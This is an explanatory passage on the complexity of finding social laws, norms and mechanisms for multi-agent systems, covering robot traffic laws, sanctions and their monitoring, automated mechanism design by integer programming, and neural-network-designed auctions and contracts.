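| Concurrent game with mean payoffs and rewards | GR(1) | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
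| Concurrent game with mean payoffs and rewards | LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Infinite game with a leader who announces a strategy | automata | PSPACE-complete | undecidable |

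## How hard is it to find norms that lead agents to a desired outcome?

A city can influence where drivers go without paying them, by blocking a turn with a barrier or fining drivers who make it. Computer scientists use the same two methods for robots and software agents that move through a system step by step. The organiser decides which actions to forbid or penalise in each situation. Researchers call these rules norms, and they call a set of prohibitions a social law.

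Finding a good social law is NP-complete if the agents always obey it, and harder if they obey only when it is in their interest.

### Traffic laws for robots

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes an imaginary building with a hundred or so robots, each with its own programmer. No single person could plan all their movements, and robots that negotiated at every encounter might spend most of their time negotiating. A law that everyone knows in advance, such as "keep to the right", avoids both problems.

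Their main example is a square grid. At each step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and two robots in the same cell collide. If the robots cannot sense each other, a law can still prevent collisions by sending them all round the same circuit. On a four-by-four grid, they visit the cells in this order and then return from 16 to 1:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
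| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Row 4 (top)** | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| **Row 3** | 11 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| **Row 2** | 16 | 15 | 14 | 5 |
| **Row 1 (bottom)** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Every robot must move at every step, so the distances between them never change and they never collide. But a robot in cell 1 that needs to reach cell 16, directly above it, has to make 15 moves, and the same trip on a 100-by-100 grid takes 9,999 moves.

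A better law is possible if robots can see the cells around them. It lays one-way streets over the grid, with alternating directions, and lets robots enter each junction in order of arrival. Inside the blocks between the streets, robots follow a stricter route. If there are at most about √n robots on an n-by-n grid, a trip that takes t steps on an empty grid takes little more than t + 2n steps under this law. A trip of n steps therefore takes about three times as long as it would without other robots, but the robots can choose their own destinations and the order of their errands.

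### When is a useful law hard to find?

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's general model, a law is a set of constraints, each of which forbids an action under a given condition. The organiser also lists focal states, the situations agents may need to move between, such as being at one of several loading bays. A law is *useful* if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that is certain to bring it to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. A law can fail to be useful by forbidding so little that other agents can get in the way, or so much that no legal plan is left.

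Finding a useful law is NP-complete in the number of states that an agent can be in. The proof turns a 3-SAT formula into a row of states, with one state for each clause, followed by a final state. To get past the clause "x or y or not-z", an agent has to perform the action "x", "y" or "not-z". The action "x" works only if the law forbids "not-x", and vice versa, just as a left turn is safe only if oncoming cars have to wait. An agent therefore cannot rely on "x" at one clause and "not-x" at another. A law that lets the agent reach the final state must make at least one term in every clause usable, and these terms give an assignment that satisfies the formula.

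The proof needs only a few possible moves in each state, so limiting their number to about log n, where n is the number of states, does not make the problem easy. But it becomes solvable in polynomial time if three more conditions hold:

- The number of focal states is fixed.
- Between any two focal states, there is a plan that always passes through the same sequence of states.
- Such a plan needs no more than about log n / log log n steps.

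With 65,536 states, for example, log n is 16 and log log n is 4 (in base 2). An agent has about 16 options at each of four steps, so there are about 16⁴ = 65,536 possible plans, no more than the number of states. The organiser can list all these plans for each pair of focal states and look for a combination that a single law permits. Dropping any one of the three conditions makes the problem NP-complete again.

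The problem is also easy if an agent's state consists of a few separate components, such as a robot's position, direction and arm position, and only a fixed number of laws affect each component. The number of laws to consider is then polynomial. Shoham and Tennenholtz add that hardness matters less here than in everyday planning, because the organiser has to find the law only once, before the robots start work.

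A system may have several useful laws. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) compares them by how little they restrict the agents and how simple they are.

### Why would an agent obey?

All these results assume that every agent obeys the law. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that this is doubtful when different people design the agents, because some laws may then be irrational to follow. Under the circuit law, for example, a robot in cell 1 could save 14 moves by stepping straight up to cell 16 whenever that cell is about to be free. A law to keep right doesn't have this problem, because a robot gains nothing by driving on the left when everyone else keeps right.

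The organiser could pay agents to accept restrictions, but may not know how much each restriction costs them. Wu, Huang and Wang (2026), in *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws*, treat this as an auction in which the organiser buys prohibitions. Each agent has a private cost per forbidden action, and the organiser knows only the probability distribution of these costs. The organiser values properties such as "robots 1 and 2 can together keep the corridor clear", and wants the set of prohibitions with the highest value minus payments.

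Suppose one prohibition is worth 12 to the organiser, and its cost to the agent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. An organiser who knew the cost could pay exactly that amount and keep 7 on average. An organiser who doesn't know it does best by offering a fixed payment of 6. The agent accepts with probability 0.6, so the organiser's average profit is 0.6 × (12 − 6) = 3.6.

With many agents and actions, one prohibition may be worthless without another. Wu and colleagues prove that choosing the best law is then FP^NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with repeated calls to a solver for NP problems. They translate the choice into an integer linear programme, which standard software can often solve. Once the organiser can choose the best law for any set of reported costs, it can calculate the payments in polynomial time.

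The auction gives agents a reason to accept the law and report their costs truthfully. But the model then deletes the forbidden actions from the system, so it does not cover an agent who takes the money and breaks the law anyway.

### Norms that change the game

In *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, Bulling and Dastani drop the assumption that agents obey the norms. Each agent has a ranked list of temporal-logic formulas with a utility for each, and its payoff is the utility of the highest-ranked formula that the course of events satisfies. The agents' preferences are public, unlike in the auction for prohibitions.

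The organiser writes a norm set with two kinds of rules. One kind defines violations, such as "a car that is parked without payment counts as a parking violation". The other attaches consequences to violations, such as "a parking violation leads to a fine of 50 euros". These rules change the facts in each state, which may change what the agents want to do.

In their example, two agents repeatedly show heads or tails. If their choices differ, two lamps go on. If both show tails, only lamp 1 goes on, and if both show heads, neither does. Agent 1 gets 1 if both lamps are ever on together, and agent 2 gets 1 if lamp 2 is ever on. The organiser wants the lamps never to be on together. Without norms, the payoffs are:

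| | Agent 2 shows heads | Agent 2 shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 shows heads** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 shows tails** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

In both equilibria the choices differ, so the organiser gets the opposite of what it wants. It therefore declares that two lit lamps are a violation, and that the consequence is to switch lamp 1 off. The state with two lit lamps then no longer exists, and in this model an action that would lead to a missing state fails. Bulling and Dastani give both agents −1 in that case:

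| | Agent 2 shows heads | Agent 2 shows tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent 1 shows heads** | 0, 0 | −1, −1 |
| **Agent 1 shows tails** | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now the agents make the same choice in both equilibria, and the lamps are never on together. The rule works as a prohibition, although the organiser wrote it as a sanction.

### The cost of controlling every equilibrium

For Bulling and Dastani, a norm set implements the desired behaviour if *every* Nash equilibrium of the new game produces it. This has to hold for each combination of preferences that the organiser considers possible. (Their definition has a loophole. It does not require that an equilibrium exist, so norms that leave the agents with no equilibrium at all also count as a success. Wooldridge and colleagues avoided this in their work on taxes by requiring at least one.)

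Checking whether a given norm set works is Π₂ᵖ-complete. Π₂ᵖ is the counterpart of Σ₂ᵖ for questions that start with "for every" instead of "there is". A norm set works if, for every combination of strategies that leads to bad behaviour, some agent would gain by changing its strategy. Although the input lists every state, there are too many strategies to try. In a system with 20 states and two actions in each, an agent has 2²⁰ strategies, more than a million, even if it always acts the same way in the same state.

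Finding a suitable norm set adds another "there is" to the front of the question, which becomes "is there a norm set such that, for every bad combination of strategies, there is a profitable deviation?" Bulling and Dastani state that this problem is Σ₃ᵖ-complete, which puts it at the third level of the polynomial hierarchy. Their proof sketch takes logical questions of the same form, "are there values of y such that, for every x, there is a z that makes the formula true?", and translates them into instances of this problem. The organiser's norms fix the values of y, and the agents' strategies fix x and z.

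An organiser has an easier task if only *some* equilibrium must be good, which is often called weak implementation, than if every equilibrium must be good, which is called strong implementation. Like the problem of setting taxes in Boolean games, weak implementation has the form "there is, for every", so it is no harder than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A longer article, *Norm-based mechanism design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2016), also places the complexity of the framework at the second and third levels.

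### Forbidding or fining?

Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan discuss the choice between prohibitions and sanctions in a survey that opens *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Journal of Applied Logics, 2018). They use the term "regimentation" for making violations impossible. The organiser can do this by building the norm into the agents' decision-making, or by ignoring forbidden actions or undoing their effects, for instance by refusing to pass on a message. These methods require control over the agents or over the effects of their actions.

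Fines require less control than barriers and leave the agents more freedom. A robot with an urgent delivery can take a forbidden shortcut and pay the fine, whereas a barrier would stop it. But fines fail with agents who put their goal above any expense. In Wooldridge and colleagues' example, no tax could make the haulier give up both rail and road, but closing both would.

The distinction is less sharp in Bulling and Dastani's model, because a norm set may change any fact that the agents care about. They acknowledge that such norms can steer agents in almost any way, and suggest limiting which facts norms can change. For example, a city's norms could impose a fine on a driver but not change whether the driver has arrived.

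Enforcement also costs money, and the cost may depend on how often the organiser has to act. Perelli's *Enforcing Equilibria in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) distinguishes norms that cost something once, like a barrier, from norms that cost something each time they apply, like a guard who turns people away. In the paper's setting, using norms to create a good equilibrium is 2EXPTIME-complete, and an algorithm in 3EXPTIME can find norms that rule out the bad equilibria. When players have LTL goals, deciding whether a good equilibrium exists is just as hard without norms.

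### Building a whole game from a description

An organiser can also describe the game it wants and have a computer construct it, instead of adding norms to an existing system. The description has to be written in a language that can express statements about equilibria. *Strategic Reasoning in Automated Mechanism Design* (Maubert, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2021) proposed a form of Strategy Logic for this, which can express statements such as "there is a strategy for each agent such that no agent gains by switching to another". It can also express comparisons between amounts of money, so it covers properties such as truthfulness and budget balance.

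At first, the aim was to check mechanisms that people had already designed. Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, in *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*, then used the logic to create new ones. One of their examples starts from the Japanese auction, where the price keeps rising until only one bidder remains. The organiser writes down some of the rules:

- The price starts at 0 and rises by a fixed amount until the item is sold or the price reaches its limit.
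- A bidder wins when all the others have dropped out.
- The winner pays the current price, and nobody else pays anything.

The last requirement is that, for every combination of the bidders' values, some Nash equilibrium gives the item to the bidder who values it most and leaves no one worse off for taking part. The computer has to fill in the rest of the game. Mittelmann and colleagues prove that some game meets the whole description.

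Their logic gives each description a score between −1 and 1 that measures how well a game satisfies it. If the basic facts in the game can take only finitely many values, so can the score. The algorithm tries the possible scores from the highest down and stops at the first one that some game achieves. It can therefore look for the best compromise when the organiser's wishes conflict, for instance when the highest welfare is incompatible with strong budget balance.

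Finding norms that lead agents to a desired outcome is undecidable in general, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. The problem becomes decidable if the organiser fixes the available actions in advance, such as "accept" and "decline", or if the agents take turns. In both cases, the agents must be able to base their actions on everything that has happened so far. If they can consider only the current state, the problem is undecidable even with these restrictions.

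The problem is decidable, but solving it can take a very long time. The running time is a tower of exponentials whose height depends on how often the description switches between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". A description that mentions a Nash equilibrium contains one such switch, and the auction examples are in 3-EXPTIME. The time can then grow like 2^(2^(2ⁿ)) for input size n, which has 78 digits at n = 3. Without the equilibrium requirement, the examples would be in 2-EXPTIME.

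Mittelmann and colleagues point out that n is the length of the description, which is usually short. This is less reassuring for the Japanese auction, because its last rule contains a separate clause for every combination of the bidders' values. Five bidders with ten possible values, no two sharing the same value, need 30,240 clauses. The rule is also weaker than the standards of classical mechanism design, because it requires only one good equilibrium for each combination of values, as if the bidders knew each other's values. *Formal verification and synthesis of mechanisms for social choice* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2024) combines checking and constructing mechanisms in one framework, and lists private valuations among the features the framework must handle.

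### Can the organiser see violations?

In Bulling and Dastani's model, every violation is detected and sanctioned at once. Real organisers have to watch what agents do, and some norms are hard to monitor even with perfect sensors.

The survey in the Journal of Applied Logics gives an example about data protection. Nobody may collect medical information without a court's authorisation. Collecting other personal information without authorisation is also a violation, but the collector can make up for it later with a specified remedy. A monitor can report illegally collected medical information immediately, but it can never conclude from a finite record that a remedy will not come, because it might still come later. A monitor therefore needs three verdicts: satisfied, violated and inconclusive. Setting a deadline for the remedy solves this particular problem.

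A monitor for a norm in LTL can also be very large, because its size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the norm. A monitor that can only halt the system can enforce norms of the form "this must never happen". If it can suppress and insert actions as well, it can also enforce norms of the form "this must happen again and again".

Imperfect sensors make a fine less effective. Suppose that a robot gains 10 by taking a forbidden shortcut and that cameras detect one violation in five. The robot expects to pay only a fifth of the fine, so the fine has to exceed 50 to deter it. If the cameras also wrongly flag one law-abiding robot in ten, breaking the law raises the probability of a fine only from 0.1 to 0.2, and the fine has to exceed 100.

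Norms are also harder to enforce if the monitors are self-interested. Suppose that watching a robot lowers a monitor's payoff by 1, and that a monitor who catches a violation receives the fine. If no robot broke the law, monitors would collect no fines, so they would stop watching. Robots would then start taking the shortcut again, so perfect obedience cannot be an equilibrium.

With a fine of 50, both monitors and robots randomise in equilibrium. Monitors watch with probability 10/50 = 0.2, which makes robots indifferent between obeying and taking the shortcut. Robots take the shortcut with probability 1/50 = 0.02, which makes monitors indifferent between watching and not watching. Raising the fine to 500 lowers the probability of a violation to 0.002. With high enough fines, an organiser can make violations as rare as it likes but cannot eliminate them.

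Accidental violations are easier to police because they keep happening even when everyone expects to be caught. If robots take the shortcut by mistake 5 percent of the time, a reward of more than 20 for each violation caught makes constant watching worthwhile.

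## What does hardness mean in practice, and how are mechanisms computed anyway?

Unless P = NP, an NP-hardness proof rules out a method that is fast and exact on every input. A method could still be usually fast, always fast but only nearly exact, or fast and exact for a special kind of game. Earlier examples include Deng and colleagues' programme, which found payment promises for random games with 70 strategies per player in a few minutes, and the minimum-cut method for agents who all rank the outcomes the same way. But none of these kinds of method is certain to exist. For the auction with four bidders whose values depend on each other's information, even a rough approximation is NP-hard.

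### Does recent progress on NP problems change anything?

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. OpenAI released solutions to 372 open math problems on 6 October, but Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that none of them brought P versus NP closer to an answer. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP in November. This is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication, and it does not settle P versus NP.

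The exponential-time hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, turned out to be false. Proposed in 1999, it held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another such algorithm, which also counts the satisfying assignments.

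The hardness theorems for mechanism design still hold, because they depend on P ≠ NP rather than the exponential-time hypothesis. The new algorithms still take more than polynomial time, and they help only with problems that translate into 3-SAT without many extra variables. The independent-set problem is one of these, so it now also has an algorithm that is faster than exponential in the number of points. But Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI's algorithm brings nothing new for the subset-sum problem, a close relative of the knapsack problem. Results that assumed the hypothesis are now unsupported, though some may still be true.

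OpenAI's algorithm changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input larger than that. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical 3-SAT solvers use. He also points out on Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could be true even if such solvers work well on the problems people care about.

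### Letting a solver search the tables

Conitzer and Sandholm's first system started from the linear programme for the best randomised mechanism. To get a deterministic mechanism, they required every probability to be 0 or 1. This turns the problem into a mixed integer programme, which they gave to CPLEX, a commercial optimisation package.

Such packages usually work by branch and bound, which the example with outcomes A, B and C can illustrate. With lotteries, the best expected welfare is 5.5, and the mild type gets B with probability 1/2. The solver splits the problem at this fraction:

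- **If the mild type gets B for certain**, the linear programme's best value is 5, and all the probabilities are already whole numbers.
- **If the mild type never gets B**, the linear programme's best value is 4.5. Deterministic mechanisms in this branch cannot do better than that, so the solver discards the whole branch.

This proves that 5 is the best a deterministic mechanism can achieve. In a larger problem, the solver keeps splitting, and its speed depends on how many branches it can discard early.

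*Automated Mechanism Design* reports average solving times for random problems with four types per agent, four outcomes and social welfare as the objective. The times are in seconds:

| Agents | Deterministic, dominant strategies | Randomised, dominant strategies | Deterministic, Bayes-Nash | Randomised, Bayes-Nash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 8.32 | 1.32 | 1.68 | 0.06 |
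| 5 | 709.85 | 48.19 | 10.47 | 0.52 |

With five agents, the table has 1,024 cells, so there are about 10⁶¹⁶ deterministic mechanisms. CPLEX found the best one in about 12 minutes on an early-2000s computer. But going from four agents to five made the search 85 times slower, so a faster computer could not handle many more agents. With four agents, adding a fifth type had a similar effect, raising the time from 8.32 to 563.73 seconds, while adding a fifth outcome raised it only to 10.91 seconds.

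Changing the objective can affect solving time more than changing the problem's size. When the organiser wanted to maximise payments under the dominant-strategy standard, CPLEX took 1.89 seconds with lotteries allowed, but had not finished after six hours without them.

Real problems may be easier than these random ones, because their utilities follow a pattern. One auction with three bidders and eight types per bidder took 5.90 seconds to solve, while random problems of the same size took 14.28 seconds on average.

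### What a computed mechanism looks like

Besides the mechanism that sometimes burns the painting, the computer found one for an arbitrator who can collect payments from the divorcing couple but counts that money as a loss. If the wife reports "high", she gets the painting and pays 2. Otherwise the husband gets it for free. His report doesn't affect the outcome, so he has no reason to lie. If the wife cares little for the painting, she gains nothing by lying, because she would pay exactly what it is worth to her.

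The painting always goes to a spouse who values it most. The couple loses only 0.4 on average, compared with 5.92 under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves, and keeps 36.88. They could keep the full 37.28 if one spouse could pay the other, as in the earlier mechanism with a payment of 10. A solver finds the best mechanism only among those the organiser's programme allows.

The computer also designed a mechanism for an arbitrator who wants to make money and must leave neither spouse worse off:

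| | Husband reports low | Husband reports high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Wife reports low** | painting burns, each spouse receives 10 | husband gets it and pays 100 |
| **Wife reports high** | wife gets it and pays 100 | wife gets it and pays 100 |

The arbitrator burns the painting 64 percent of the time and pays 20 in compensation each time, but average profit is still 0.36 × 100 − 0.64 × 20 = 23.2. Selling the painting to the husband for 2 when both report "low" would reduce average profit to 21.6, because a husband who loves it would then report "low" too, and pay 2 instead of 100 whenever his wife cares little for it.

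Sellers at auctions hold back items for the same reason. In one test, two bidders each valued an item at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability. The computed auction leaves the item unsold if both bids are below 0.5 and otherwise gives it to the highest bidder. *Applications of Automated Mechanism Design* points out that this reproduces Myerson's optimal auction. The computation solved only this case and did not produce Myerson's general rule.

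The computer also designed auctions for which no general rule was known. In one, two bidders compete for two items. Each item is worth 2 to a bidder who strongly wants it and 1 otherwise, and a bidder who strongly wants both gets an extra 2 for having the pair. The computed auction earns 3.9375 on average, while the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction earns 2.6875.

Computing a mechanism for a specific case can also avoid an impossibility theorem's limits, or at least reduce the resulting loss. Suppose two people are deciding whether to build a bridge that costs 6 and share the cost. The first values it at 1 or 10 and the second at 2 or 11. In general, no mechanism can guarantee that people build such a project exactly when it is worthwhile, pay exactly what it costs and never lose by taking part. For this bridge, the computed mechanism does all of this under the Bayes-Nash standard. Under the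 dominant-strategy standard, the computed mechanism does not always lead them to build the bridge when it is worthwhile. If only the second person values it highly, they build it with probability 0.67.

### Searching over menus instead of tables

The search can be faster when only one agent reports a type and there are no payments. A truthful deterministic mechanism then amounts to a menu of outcomes chosen by the organiser, and the agent gets its favourite. If the agent has several favourites, the organiser picks the one that suits the organiser best. The agent can't gain by lying about its type, because telling the truth already gets it the best outcome on the menu.

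With 30 types and 20 outcomes, there are about 10³⁹ tables but only about a million menus. Conitzer and Sandholm's algorithm goes through the outcomes one at a time and decides whether each is on the menu. At each step, it calculates an upper bound on how well the organiser can do with any menu completed from that point. To calculate the bound, it assumes that each type gets the outcome the organiser likes best among those that have not been ruled out and that the type likes at least as much as everything already on the menu.

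In the example with A, B and C, the bounds are:

| Decided so far | Mild type | Strong type | Bound on expected welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | C | A | 6 |
| A is on the menu | B | A | 5 |
| A is on the menu, B is not | A | A | 4.5 |
| A is not on the menu | C | C | 4 |

The algorithm first tries the menu with all three outcomes. The mild type picks B and the strong type picks A, for an expected welfare of 5. No other branch has a bound above 5, so the search ends without examining any menu that lacks A.

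*Automated Mechanism Design* compares two versions of this search with CPLEX. One explores each branch to the end before going back. The other sets a target value and lowers the target each time it fails to find a mechanism that good. The random test problems had either 20 outcomes and up to about 90 types, or 30 types and up to about 30 outcomes. Both versions were much faster than CPLEX, especially with many types.

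Their lead was smaller in a test based on barter, where one trader sets the rules for swapping goods with another. The test had five goods, which can be divided in 32 ways, and up to 50 types for the second trader. A bundle's value was the sum of its goods' values. CPLEX benefited from this structure, which the menu search didn't use, and seemed likely to outperform it on larger problems.

### Repairing a mechanism step by step

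Exact methods look for the best mechanism among all truthful ones. In *Incremental Mechanism Design* (2007), Conitzer and Sandholm suggested instead starting with a simple mechanism that agents can manipulate, then removing their reasons to lie one by one.

In the example with A, B and C, the obvious starting point is to give the mild type C and the strong type A, but this tempts the mild type to lie. Giving the mild type B instead removes the temptation, and this single repair produces the best deterministic mechanism, with a welfare of 5. Giving the mild type A would also stop the lie, but welfare would be only 4.5. The result can therefore depend on which repair the organiser chooses, and it is not guaranteed to be optimal.

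Variants of the method lead to well-known mechanisms, including Vickrey-Clarke-Groves and plurality voting with a runoff. Under plurality voting, supporters of a hopeless candidate have a reason to vote for one of the two leaders instead. A runoff lets them help choose between the two leaders without misreporting their favourite in the first round. Voters still sometimes have a reason to lie, as the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies.

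The organiser can also stop refining the mechanism before it is fully truthful, if the remaining profitable lies are hard to find. The risk, as with leaving the hard computation to the agents, is that good software may find those lies.

### Decisions that repeat over time

An organiser who deals with the same agent repeatedly can use future decisions as rewards. Suppose a worker can have one day off in the next two days. On each day, a day off is equally likely to be worth 10 (urgent) or 2 (not urgent) to the worker. If the employer were deciding about only one day, the worker would always claim it was urgent. With two days, a worker who takes the first off loses the second, which is worth 6 on average. The worker therefore claims urgency on the first day only if it is true.

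Zhang and Conitzer's *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2021) studies such problems in general. In each period, the agent reports the state of the world, the organiser acts, and the action can influence the next state. The organiser and the agent may value actions differently. For a fixed number of periods, Zhang and Conitzer give an efficient algorithm for finding the best mechanism, with or without payments. If the number of periods can grow, it is hard even to approximate the best value within a certain constant factor. The organiser's best action can depend on everything the agent has reported so far, and with ten possible states there are a million possible histories after six periods.

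### Auctions designed by neural networks

All these methods need a list of the agents' types. In 2019, Paul Dütting and colleagues trained neural networks to design auctions without such a list. A network takes the bids as input and returns each bidder's chance of getting each item and the payments. During training, a computer draws bidders at random and adjusts the network to raise the auction's revenue.

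As Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) explain in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, some conditions are built into the network, such as never selling an item twice. Truthfulness is not. Instead, training includes a penalty for each bidder's regret, which is the most that the bidder could gain by lying. For a bidder i with true value vᵢ, it is

max over v′ᵢ of [uᵢ(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)],

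where uᵢ is the bidder's value for what it gets minus its payment, for the given bids. If the truth brings a bidder 3 and the best lie brings 3.02, for example, the regret is 0.02. Training increases the weight of the penalty until average regret is close to zero.

The computer has to search for the most profitable lie and may miss it, so measured regret can be too low. Average regret can also be tiny while a few bidders could gain a lot by lying, which matters if those bidders have software that looks for profitable lies.

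### Learning to change the payoffs of a game

Thoma and colleagues apply the same idea to games where everyone knows the payoffs. They train one network to propose payments or taxes for any two-player game with two to 16 actions per player. Improving the proposals gradually requires calculating how a small change in the payoffs would change the players' behaviour. Nash equilibria are unsuitable for this because they are hard to compute, a game can have several, and a small change can make one disappear.

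Thoma and colleagues therefore assume that the players follow a correlated equilibrium, a random plan that privately recommends an action to each player. They allow plans in which no player can gain more than 0.01 by disobeying, and select the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly. This plan is unique and changes continuously with the payoffs. They train a second network in advance to predict it, and use that network to determine in which direction the first network should adjust the payments. They also test a weaker "coarse" version of the equilibrium, where players must decide whether to disobey their recommendation before they see it.

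The experiments cover three tasks:

- **Contracts.** The organiser sees only the result of the players' work and pays them according to it. In the paper's example, a father comes home to find the Christmas tree standing, burned down or not set up, and does not know which of his two children helped.
- **Target behaviour.** The organiser wants a game whose equilibrium matches given probabilities for every combination of actions.
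- **Scheduling.** Two players each choose a machine for their job, and the organiser sets taxes so that the last machine finishes sooner.

Thoma and colleagues evaluated each design twice, first with the equilibrium that the second network predicted and then with one from an exact solver:

| Task | Equilibrium | Result with the predicted equilibrium | Result with the solver's equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
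| Contracts: change in the organiser's profit | correlated | +0.25 | +0.05 |
| | coarse | +0.33 | +0.20 |
| Target behaviour: distance from the target | correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| | coarse | 0.043 | 0.071 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time | correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 |
| | coarse | −0.211 | −0.050 |

The designs beat doing nothing on average, and the distances are well below 0.400, the distance for a game where every combination of actions is equally likely. But in several rows, most of the benefit disappears when the solver's results replace the predictions. In the first row, the contracts did no harm in 79 percent of games according to the predictions, but in only 52 percent according to the solver. In the rest, the organiser would have done better to offer no contract. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the first network learns to exploit the second one's errors, and suggest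 training both together.

The learned contracts are also not optimal. A simple local search starting from them raised the average gain in the first row from 0.05 to 0.29. Neural networks do not avoid the problem of large inputs here either, because the computation grows in proportion to the payoff table, and thus exponentially with the number of players.

### Can anyone certify a learned mechanism?

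In 2020, Michael Curry and colleagues showed how to measure a learned auction's regret exactly. They changed the network's design so that an integer programme could represent it without error. Solving the programme gives the most a bidder could gain by lying, including through lies that the training missed. But each result covers only one combination of the bidders' values, and an auction with continuous values has infinitely many.

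Another approach is to make lying useless by design. With a single buyer, the network can produce a priced menu of bundles or lotteries, and the buyer picks the best one. This is truthful however badly the network has learned, and poor training only reduces revenue. With several bidders, each can have a menu that depends only on the others' bids, but two bidders may then choose the same item. GemNet, which Tonghan Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, prevents this by using mixed integer programmes to correct the prices after training, and the finished auction is exactly truthful.

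Neither method proves that an auction's revenue is close to the best possible. If the organiser can list all the types, they can check this by solving the linear programme for randomised mechanisms, because no truthful mechanism for those types can earn more than the programme's optimum. With many items, the programme is too large to solve, so the organiser can usually compare a learned auction only with simpler ones, such as selling the items separately or all together.
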